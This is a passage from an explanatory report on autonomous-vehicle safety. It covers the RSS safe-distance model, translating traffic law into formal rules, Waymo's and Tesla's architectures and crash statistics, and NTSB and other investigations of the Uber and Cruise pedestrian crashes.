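It also assumes that the car knows how well both vehicles can brake. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many things that change a car's braking, from worn tyres and overheated brakes to better brakes fitted by the owner. The driverless car has to estimate their effect on both its own braking and that of a stranger's car. Weast worked at Intel, which funded the research and was then Mobileye's parent company.

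Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses because it compares only the places where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car doing 30 m/s can brake at 8 m/s², and the lorry ahead is doing 20 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². Ignoring response time, the car stops in 56 metres and the lorry in 67, so the formula requires no gap between them. But the car is faster than the lorry for the first two seconds and gains 10 metres on it. If the car started 5 metres behind, it would hit the lorry before either had stopped. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman and colleagues added a second equation to cover it.

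Ice causes a larger problem. For two cars travelling at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps ranging from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car can brake. A typical gap is about 40 metres when both cars have good grip, but nearly 700 metres when only the rear car is on ice. This can happen on a single stretch of road if the front car brakes on a cleared tyre track and the rear car brakes on ice beside it.

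Their solution is to divide the operating domain into many small ones, such as "flat, dry motorway" and "hill with possible ice", and to prove a safe distance for each. The car switches between them as conditions change, for example by assuming ice on a bridge when the temperature is near freezing. Each proof holds within its own domain, but the car may still pick the wrong domain.

### Cut-ins and hidden children

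The proof also assumes that other road users keep within limits, which a driver who cuts in may not do. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s moves into the lane 20 metres ahead of a driverless car travelling at 30 m/s, where the formula again requires a gap of 59 metres. Under RSS, the other driver should have stopped moving sideways and is responsible for any crash. The driverless car must still try to avoid one by braking or swerving, and then restore a safe gap. That is easy if the other car keeps its speed. If the other car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the driverless car would need a gap of 32 metres even if it braked equally hard, so it will crash unless it can swerve.

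A child behind a parked vehicle is harder to allow for, because a self-driving car cannot respond to someone it has not detected. If a child runs out 10 metres ahead, a car with a half-second response time and brakes of 8 m/s² can stop in time only from about 33 km/h or less. RSS lets the car assume that hidden people will not move faster than a set limit, which depends on the place and on who has priority, so the car does not have to drive that slowly past every parked vehicle. Koopman and colleagues accept the need for such assumptions, since treating every parked vehicle as if it hid a child would bring traffic to a halt. They suggest changing the assumption with the circumstances. For example, a car could slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street, and assume a child is less likely to appear in the middle of the night.

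RSS also lets a car approach a crossing at normal speed when a pedestrian is waiting there at a red light. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible. Many human drivers would slow down if the pedestrian were a small child. A car could therefore obey RSS and still cause deaths that a more cautious driver would have avoided, so showing that a car was not to blame for its crashes does not show that it does little harm.

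RSS can also blame drivers who don't deserve it. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS may hold a driver responsible for departing from the proper response even when this helps someone else. For example, a driver who swerves to save a child and scrapes a neighboring car has broken the RSS rules.

### Caution and traffic flow

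A longer gap makes the proof's assumptions more likely to hold, but it leaves room for fewer cars. If every car is 5 metres long and travels at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour with 83-metre gaps and about 2,300 with 42-metre gaps. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into longer gaps, and the driverless car must then drop back.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters control this trade-off. If engineers set b_max to infinity, the front car can never brake harder than they assumed, but the driverless car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example with b_min = 6, the gap grows from 42 to 98 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because the choice determines what every driver may expect of others. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its free RSS software, likewise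 describes the values as undefined and "open for discussion/regulation".

Some researchers instead estimate the parameters of this explicit formula from data. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how other vehicles will move, infers their braking and acceleration limits from recorded paths, partly to avoid excessive caution. This makes the distances more realistic but weakens the guarantee, because the estimated limits may be wrong for another driver.

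### Tests on recorded traffic

Published tests give RSS some support, though they are small and the choice of events affects the results. *On the Development of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Distance by an RSS Model* describes a study that adjusted the RSS parameters using dangerous car-following events recorded in Shanghai. The adjusted version was safer than both the original and the human drivers. But the researchers had selected moments when the drivers were already in danger, which makes the drivers easier to outperform. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) report in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that another study used 200 cut-ins from the same recordings to adjust and evaluate RSS.

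Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre compared RSS with the formulas in UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping on motorways. These formulas determine which crashes a car should be able to prevent. The team concluded that the formulas sometimes don't account for what a good driver can achieve by slowing down gently and early. It proposed a formula in which the car brakes in proportion to the threat, and the regulation now includes it.

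Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, then tested two of the regulation's formulas, though not RSS, on 38 real near-crashes in which a slower vehicle had cut in. They removed the human driver's braking from each recording and used a formula to set when the car braked. The older formula, which is supposed to represent a "competent and careful" driver, generally braked later than the human drivers had and crashed in three cases. The newer one braked much earlier than the drivers, and Olleja and colleagues judged it overly careful.

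The selection of events favours the human drivers. Every event was a near-crash, meaning the driver had avoided a collision, and the researchers had excluded distracted drivers. The older formula's three crashes in 38 events therefore do not show that it is worse than an average driver, but they do show that a formula can become part of a regulation before anyone has checked it against real emergencies.

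### A standard for assumptions

RSS influenced IEEE 2846, a technical standard from the engineering association IEEE, through its ideas and the people involved. The IEEE working group was originally named after a ["formal model"](S27) for automated driving decisions.

 IEEE (2022) reported that Weast had chaired the group for more than two years before Francesca Favaro of Waymo took over as acting chair.

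The standard, published in April 2022, lists the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour by other road users that a safety model must take into account in a set of traffic scenarios. It does not require companies to use RSS, but whichever formula they use, they must consider how the car in front might brake. According to the IEEE working group's page (*WG*), a companion document from 2024 offers methods for choosing the values, and the standard itself neither covers perception errors nor guarantees the safety of the whole system. Compliance is therefore evidence that a company has considered the right assumptions, but not that its cars drive safely.

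### Turning traffic law into logic

Good driving requires more than keeping a safe distance. RSS would let a car cross a solid line on an empty road, because there is nobody to hit. Conversely, Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* argues that following the letter of the law does not ensure low risk. A driverless car needs both safe-distance rules and traffic laws, but lawmakers wrote the laws for people, who can interpret them.

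German law, for example, says that the distance to the vehicle ahead must generally be large enough to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, uses this version:

d = v_r·t + v_r²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

where t is the reaction time. This is the RSS formula without the allowance for acceleration. With the numbers from the first example, it gives 71 metres instead of 83. Both are reasonable readings of the same duty, and the statute does not say which is right. The word "generally" has also disappeared from the formula, along with whatever exceptions it was meant to allow.

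Rules about the order of events need a different notation. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, so that engineers can write

always (red light → (do not enter the junction until green light))

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys such translations of German law and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. Some versions of the logic also measure how well a car complies. A car that keeps 50 metres where the rule requires 42 has 8 metres to spare, and that margin is more useful to a planner than a yes-or-no answer. But the red-light formula is still wrong when a police officer waves traffic through, unless someone adds that exception.

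### Ranked rules

Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule at once. If a lorry has stopped in a lane beside a solid line, a car behind it must either cross the line or wait, perhaps for a very long time. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes how engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy handled such conflicts by ranking the rules. Each rule in a rulebook has a measure of how badly a plan violates it. The car chooses the plan that violates the highest-ranked rule least, and uses lower-ranked rules only to break ties.

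Here is a simple rulebook for the lorry, with the most important rule on the left. The figures show how far each plan violates each rule.

| Plan | Keep a safe distance from oncoming cars | Do not stay blocked for over 60 seconds | Do not cross a solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait ten minutes for the lorry to leave | 0 | 540 seconds | 0 |
| Pass at once | 20 metres too close | 0 | 25 metres |
| Let the oncoming car go by, then pass | 0 | 0 | 25 metres |

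The car picks the third plan. If the engineers swapped the last two rules, it would wait ten minutes instead. They also have to word the rules carefully. If they replaced the rule about being blocked with "arrive as soon as possible", the car would cross a solid line to pass a cyclist and save one second, because even the smallest delay would outweigh any amount of line-crossing.

Engineers do not have to rank every pair of rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that two rules may also be equally important, or have no defined order. If two rules have no defined order, the car needs some other way to choose between plans that each do better on one of them. Companies can also add regional rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, to an international rulebook.

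The best ranking may depend on the situation too. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of simulated driving tests, groups its rules into categories such as safety, comfort and predictability to others, and lets engineers reorder the groups. At a busy junction, for instance, predictability might rank higher because hesitation can confuse other drivers. Each new ordering is a judgement that someone must justify. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that rulebooks need explicit documentation for this purpose, and that an international safety standard, ISO 21448, requires companies to be able to trace a specification back to its assumptions.

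### Language models as translators

Translating a whole traffic code by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which used GPT-4 and an older model to turn German and Vienna Convention rules into temporal logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) uses four stages to produce rules in Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives requirements for particular driving scenarios from traffic laws.

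Here the language model works before the car is on the road, so people have time to check its output. *SanDRA* keeps the formal rules outside the model because a model that receives traffic rules in its prompt may interpret them ambiguously. A computer can confirm that a translated rule is valid logic, but not that it means the same as the law. Engineers could test the meaning by running each rule on traffic scenes that lawyers have already judged, including exceptions such as the stopped lorry and the police officer. Where the lawyers disagree, a regulator or court would have to decide what the car should do.

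## Are driverless cars with separate safety checks safer than end-to-end ones?

Waymo says that its cars check every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws before following it. Tesla has trained a single network to drive, and argues that rule-based regulation does not suit it. Both companies run robotaxis in Austin, Texas. Crash records show that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, and probably less often than Tesla's robotaxis, but it is unclear from the records how much of the difference comes from the checks.

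### What Waymo's checking layer does

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a blog post from December 2025, describes a large network with several parts. One combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser scanners). Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, it can prompt the car to turn round even though there is room to pass. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car. The full network is too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains a smaller one to reproduce its behaviour.

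The parts of Waymo's network exchange both embeddings and explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Embeddings are lists of numbers that can carry almost any detail of a scene, but people cannot read them. Waymo trains all the parts together by passing errors back through the whole network, as in an end-to-end system. The explicit descriptions let other software check the network's work, and a separate layer in the car does this for each path.

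In August 2026 Waymo called this layer a "separate, AI-based safety system". It checks each path against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. But the layer also uses reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", and any learned part could misjudge an unfamiliar scene, just as the network it checks could. Neither post explains which checks are formulas and which are learned.

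The layer may also share some of the network's mistakes. According to the December post, the decoder that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals and the network misses a pedestrian, the layer could miss the pedestrian too. The rover that Nesti and colleagues tested avoided this problem because its monitor took its own distance readings from a laser scanner.

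Waymo's design offers some support to both sides of the argument about hybrids. Marcus would recommend its explicit objects, detailed maps and hard limits. But Waymo has also replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, and its statement that data should determine what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors" is close to Sutton's view. Waymo has not revealed how much of its "AI-based" checker is learned, so the checker is weak evidence for either side. The design fits the narrow claim that a dangerous machine needs explicit limits, but not the idea that people should write down most of what it knows.

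Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. The interview includes no test results to support this. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo because of its long head start.

### What Tesla, Wayve and Waabi say

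Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said in a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the company once used "an explicit, modular approach because it was so much easier to debug". Tesla abandoned it because "codifying human values was really difficult". Engineers writing rules must decide, for example, how long a car should wait behind a stopped lorry before it crosses a solid line. A network can learn an answer from how people drive, and Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Elluswamy considers this a main advantage of Tesla's current approach.

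Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its request for exemptions from a UN regulation on driver assistance, calls the network "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". One exemption would let Full Self-Driving (FSD) exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic. Tesla examined 708 European samples in which the car had done so. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it was going no faster than the median car around it. A checker that enforced the posted limit would prevent this, and engineers would have to test whether enforcing the limit or matching traffic causes fewer crashes.

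Tesla's cars have safeguards besides the network. One is automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the car detects an obstacle it may hit. The dossier reports how often this happens while FSD is driving. Emergency braking adds more protection if it can detect obstacles that the driving network misses. In the supervised version of FSD, the car also monitors the driver and slows to a stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings.

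Wayve, a British company, has promoted end-to-end driving since 2017. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes replacing the usual stages with "one end-to-end neural network" in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He wants vehicles with "the onboard intelligence to make their own decisions" instead of hand-engineered systems that depend on detailed maps. Wayve argues that its network can adapt more easily to new cities. Axios groups Waabi with Tesla and Wayve, and reports that these companies describe their systems as capable of humanlike reasoning.

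An end-to-end network can still have a separate check on its output, so readers cannot tell from the label "end-to-end" whether a particular Wayve or Waabi vehicle has one.

### Combined designs at GM, Mobileye and Nvidia

GM argues that putting checks around a single network, which it calls "end-to-end with safety guardrails", improves safety but leaves the network hard to inspect and test. It prefers a compound AI design, in which the path generator receives both embeddings and a readable list of road users and map features. Guardrails then check the path against physics, drivable space and safety margins. GM also uses the list in training to penalise collisions and crossing road boundaries, so the same rule can be a soft constraint during training and a hard one on the road. The design is close to Waymo's, but GM supports it with an engineering argument and gives no crash rates.

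Mobileye also uses the term compound AI. Its version joins learned components to explicit driving rules, including the RSS formulas.

At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a design that runs two complete driving systems side by side, a learned one called Alpamayo and a conventional one. An evaluator lets Alpamayo drive when it is confident of handling the situation, and otherwise gives control to the conventional system. This resembles the Simplex design, but Nvidia's evaluator relies on confidence instead of calculating whether the backup can still act in time, and a learned driver may be wrong even when its confidence is high.

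### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's researchers have published two comparisons of its cars with human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first covered 7.1 million driverless miles, over which Waymo had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The second covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

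Waymo now applies the same method to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It calculates a human crash rate from police records and total miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense districts. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% of these crashes that drivers do not report to the police.

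By this method, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. With about 180 crashes in total, the 95% range for the reduction is about 79% to 85%, accounting only for chance. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Waymo cars had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. With so few crashes, the range for that percentage is wider, from about 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

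The table compares the number of injury crashes of each main type that Waymo's cars had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
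| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total. A car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, but it can avoid braking hard without reason. A checking layer could cause more of these crashes if it makes the car brake hard unnecessarily.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides an independent comparison by researchers working with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. NHTSA requires companies to report even very minor collisions by automated cars, so the researchers read the description of each one from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. Of Waymo's driverless collisions, 64 met or might have met that standard.

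Over about 50 million miles, this gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% range of 0.25 to 0.40. Its cars ran into the vehicle ahead in two crashes, a rate 91% below that of human drivers, while another vehicle hit them from behind in 13. Some other results are too uncertain to use. With three cyclist crashes, for example, the true rate could be from 0.38 to 3.69 times the human rate. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that sample was also small.

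The choice of human benchmark matters more than the narrow statistical ranges suggest. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. Waymo's weighting towards busy districts and differences in the area covered probably explain much of the remaining gap. Waymo's injury rate in the city, 0.67, is still about half of the 1.27 benchmark, even though Waymo's count includes minor injuries that many people would not have reported. Both benchmarks therefore support the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less, but the 90% reduction it reports for San Francisco depends heavily on its adjustments.

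Waymo's cars are also newer than most of the human-driven cars they are compared with, so an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo added a comparison with the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these newest cars over 25.3 million miles.

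Waymo's injury rate is also lower because its cars often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. This probably does not explain most of the gap, because crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent, and those depend less on who was in the Waymo.

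### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis have driven far less. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by early 2026, or one every 57,000 miles, when most of the cars still carried a safety monitor. By Tesla's figures, an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. Fortune also used a federal estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles, by which the robotaxis crashed eight times as often as people. These ratios are unreliable because the robotaxi count includes minor contacts that human drivers often do not report.

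Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In July it announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). But federal records list three driverless crashes a month from May to July, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla. By the end of September, there had been 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles.

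If both mileage figures are right, the robotaxis' crash rate fell, although Motorhead concludes that the cars are getting worse. Nine of the crashes happened by the end of July and 15 in the next two months, but the distance driven grew about fivefold after Tesla's July announcement.

Tesla's robotaxis had 24 crashes in 2 million miles, or 12 per million, with a 95% range of about 8 to 18. The fairest available comparison is with all of Waymo's reported driverless collisions, however minor. Teoh and colleagues' data contain 372 of these in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. NHTSA has since raised the damage threshold for reports, so Tesla can leave out some minor crashes that Waymo had to include. These figures suggest that Tesla's robotaxis crash more often than Waymo's did, although the periods and places differ and Teoh and colleagues removed some incidents that Motorhead may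 have counted.

Tesla's two million miles are too few to compare its injury crash rate with Waymo's. Over that distance, Tesla would have had about one injury crash at Waymo's Austin rate, and six or seven at the human rate that Waymo uses for Austin. The records include at least one driverless crash that put someone in hospital, but a single crash is compatible with a rate well below Waymo's or several times higher than Waymo's.

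The newest vehicles add little evidence so far. Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in its first two months, but without mileage we can't calculate a crash rate.

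### Tesla's supervised driving

Tesla has much more data on FSD (Supervised), which requires a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. For the 12 months to February 2026, the company reported one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, according to figures reproduced in Basenor's *Tesla FSD Safety Data*. The rate for all US vehicles was about eight times as high, at one per 660,000 miles. But the rate for Teslas that people drove themselves with features such as automatic emergency braking was only about 2.4 times as high, at one per 2.2 million miles.

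Tesla's dossier separates results by road type, which matters because 63% of FSD miles are on highways, compared with 46% for the manually driven cars. On other roads, the rate of major collisions was 40% to 69% lower with FSD. In early results from Europe, Tesla reports no highway collisions in 41.9 million kilometres with FSD, compared with 88 in 429.3 million for manually driven Teslas (EVWire, 2026). At the manual rate, the FSD cars would have had about 8.6 collisions, so having none is unlikely to be due to chance.

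Selection is a more likely explanation, because drivers choose when to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data do not adjust for weather, congestion, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvre. Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that drivers tend to use FSD on easier miles. He also objects that Tesla counts only crashes within five seconds of FSD being active, while federal reports use 30 seconds, and that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that would report them. He concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

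Even the comparison with the national average depends partly on data from Teslas. Tesla says US data do not divide collisions between highways and other roads in the way it needs, so it splits the average using the pattern in its own manually driven fleet. Outsiders also cannot easily check the results. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, note that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn from them.

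The biggest problem with using Supervised FSD to compare the two architectures is that the end-to-end network's safety check is an attentive driver. Its collision rate therefore shows how well the network, the driver and the emergency brakes work together. The dossier reports that emergency braking activated 74% to 84% less often per mile with FSD than with manual driving. The network may have got into fewer dangerous situations, or the drivers may have taken over before the brakes had to act.

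### Why the records do not isolate the architecture

Even perfect crash statistics would compare entire services, which differ in many ways besides the checking layer.

| | Waymo robotaxis | Tesla robotaxis | Tesla FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar, lidar | Mainly cameras | Mainly cameras |
| Human help | Remote advice | Remote advice and remote driving | A driver in the car |
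| Where it drives | Mapped urban areas | Limited service areas | Wherever owners use it |
| Distance | 271 million driverless miles | Nearly 2 million driverless miles | Nearly 2 billion miles in 2025 |
| Public data | Mileage and crash lists | Crash reports with redactions | Company totals and redacted reports |

Any of these differences could change the crash rate. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo's models detected much more with all three types of sensor than with one or more removed. If a Tesla hits a pedestrian it failed to detect in the dark, lidar might have prevented the crash even without a checking layer. Remote help matters too. Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a person was driving the car remotely, and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox. Those five crashes don't directly show how well the network drives, although in four of them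 the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed before the person took over.

Cars with similar designs can also have very different records. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco crashed less often than the human benchmark while those of GM's Cruise crashed much more often, though both companies used lidar, radar and detailed maps. How well a system is built and tested, and which streets it drives on, can evidently matter as much as its broad type.

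Waymo's history offers a slightly better comparison, because the company stayed the same while its software changed. Teoh and colleagues note that an earlier study put the crash rate of Google's cars, Waymo's predecessors, 64% below the human rate, while their own figure is 68%. Between the two studies, Waymo moved from many specialised modules towards fewer, larger models. This suggests that relying more on learning did not make the cars less safe. But the early cars had test drivers, and the sensors and cities also changed, so the comparison provides only weak evidence about learning. It provides no evidence about the checking layer.

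### Switching the checks off

A better experiment would use one car, with the same sensors, maps and driving network, and change only the checking layer. Nobody should switch the layer off in a driverless car on a public street, but engineers can do so in simulation. They would run each scenario twice, once with the layer on and once with it off, and let the surrounding traffic react. Suppose that over N scenarios, b crashes happen only with the layer off and c happen only with it on. Then

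net crashes prevented per scenario = (b − c) / N

Only scenarios in which exactly one version crashes affect the comparison. If, out of a million scenarios, the car crashed only without the layer in b = 40 and only with it in c = 10, the layer would prevent a net 30 crashes per million scenarios. The statistical uncertainty in b − c is roughly ±2√(b + c), or ±14, so 30 would be a clear benefit. Engineers should also weight each crash by severity, since a layer that prevented one death but caused several dented bumpers would be worth having. They would need to choose the scenarios without knowing which ones the layer handles well, and the result would still depend on how realistic the simulator is.

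On the road, the layer could run in cars with human drivers, where it would record each time it would have intervened but leave the brakes alone. Engineers could then work out how many real crashes it would have flagged in time and how often it would have intervened unnecessarily.

False alarms could cancel out the safety benefit of a separate checker. Suppose supervised FSD has one major collision every 5.3 million miles, as Tesla reports, and a checker tested silently, without braking the car, raises a false alarm every 1,000 miles. That is 5,300 false alarms for each major collision. If the checker were then allowed to brake, and one in 5,300 false alarms caused a major rear-end collision, the car would have as many major collisions as before, even if the checker prevented all the original ones. A silent test can count the false alarms, but engineers would need simulation or a test track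 to estimate how many would cause rear-end collisions.

Waymo could run these tests with the records and simulator it already has, but its two posts give no results with the layer off. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at the self-driving company Woven Planet made this kind of comparison in *SafetyNet* (2021). They trained a network on 300 hours of human driving to plan a car's path, then added a rule-based layer that checked each plan for collisions and physical feasibility and replaced any that failed. The layer reduced collisions by 95% compared with the network alone, and the combined system also drove a real car in downtown San Francisco.

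That is good evidence that a simple explicit check can make a learned planner much safer. But 300 hours is very little training by today's standards, and a weak planner makes many mistakes for a check to catch. A network trained on hundreds of millions of miles should make fewer obvious mistakes, so the same check would probably prevent a smaller share of its crashes, and the check's false alarms would matter more.

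## When driverless cars have failed, which part was at fault?

Crash rates are used to compare whole services, but investigators can sometimes trace a single failure to a learned model, a programmed rule or a person. The car may have lacked a rule it needed, failed to apply a rule it had, or applied the rule with bad results. Adding a rule is an obvious remedy only in the first case.

Some official documents on these failures are stronger evidence than others. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates accidents and determines their probable cause. A recall report is a company's own description of a defect, filed with NHTSA. NHTSA opens an investigation or a petition before it has reached any findings. These documents rarely identify which parts of the software are neural networks, but learned models usually recognise objects and predict their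 movements, while ordinary code usually sets limits on braking.

### Uber in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat ready to take over. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software recorded.

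| Seconds before impact | Classified her as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
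| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. A programmed rule made this much worse by having the software ignore an object's earlier positions in predicting its path whenever the object's label changed. The software therefore kept treating a woman walking across the road as something that had just appeared. The design also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a path from someone's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

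The car detected her early enough to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², increasing its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. From 44 mph, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop, 26 while the braking built up and 16 at full braking. The car was about 108 metres away when the radar first detected her, and still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. Marcus's rule about big things would have helped because it requires tracking an object but not identifying it.

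The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was meant to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was meant to take over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had programmed the car to sound a warning and slow gently in such cases, but not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

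The delay probably mattered less than the software's limits on braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only slightly, from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Tempe police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Braking that hard would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had responded instantly.

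The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's design switched off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed ideal sensors, but the results suggest that a separate, simpler check could have saved her.

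The operator was Uber's main safeguard. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

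Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Afterwards, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its label changed and brake as hard as its limits allowed even if it could not avoid a collision. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. All three changed programmed behaviour, and none required a better classifier.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, as Carrier Management (2024) reports. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over. She survived with serious injuries.

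Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found several errors in perception. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the system failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's position. These errors led the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

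Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible because it clears the lane. The car also had a suitable response to a serious collision, but inaccurate perception prevented that response. Adding a rule such as "make an emergency stop after hitting a person" would not have helped if the software applied it only when it had correctly located the person.

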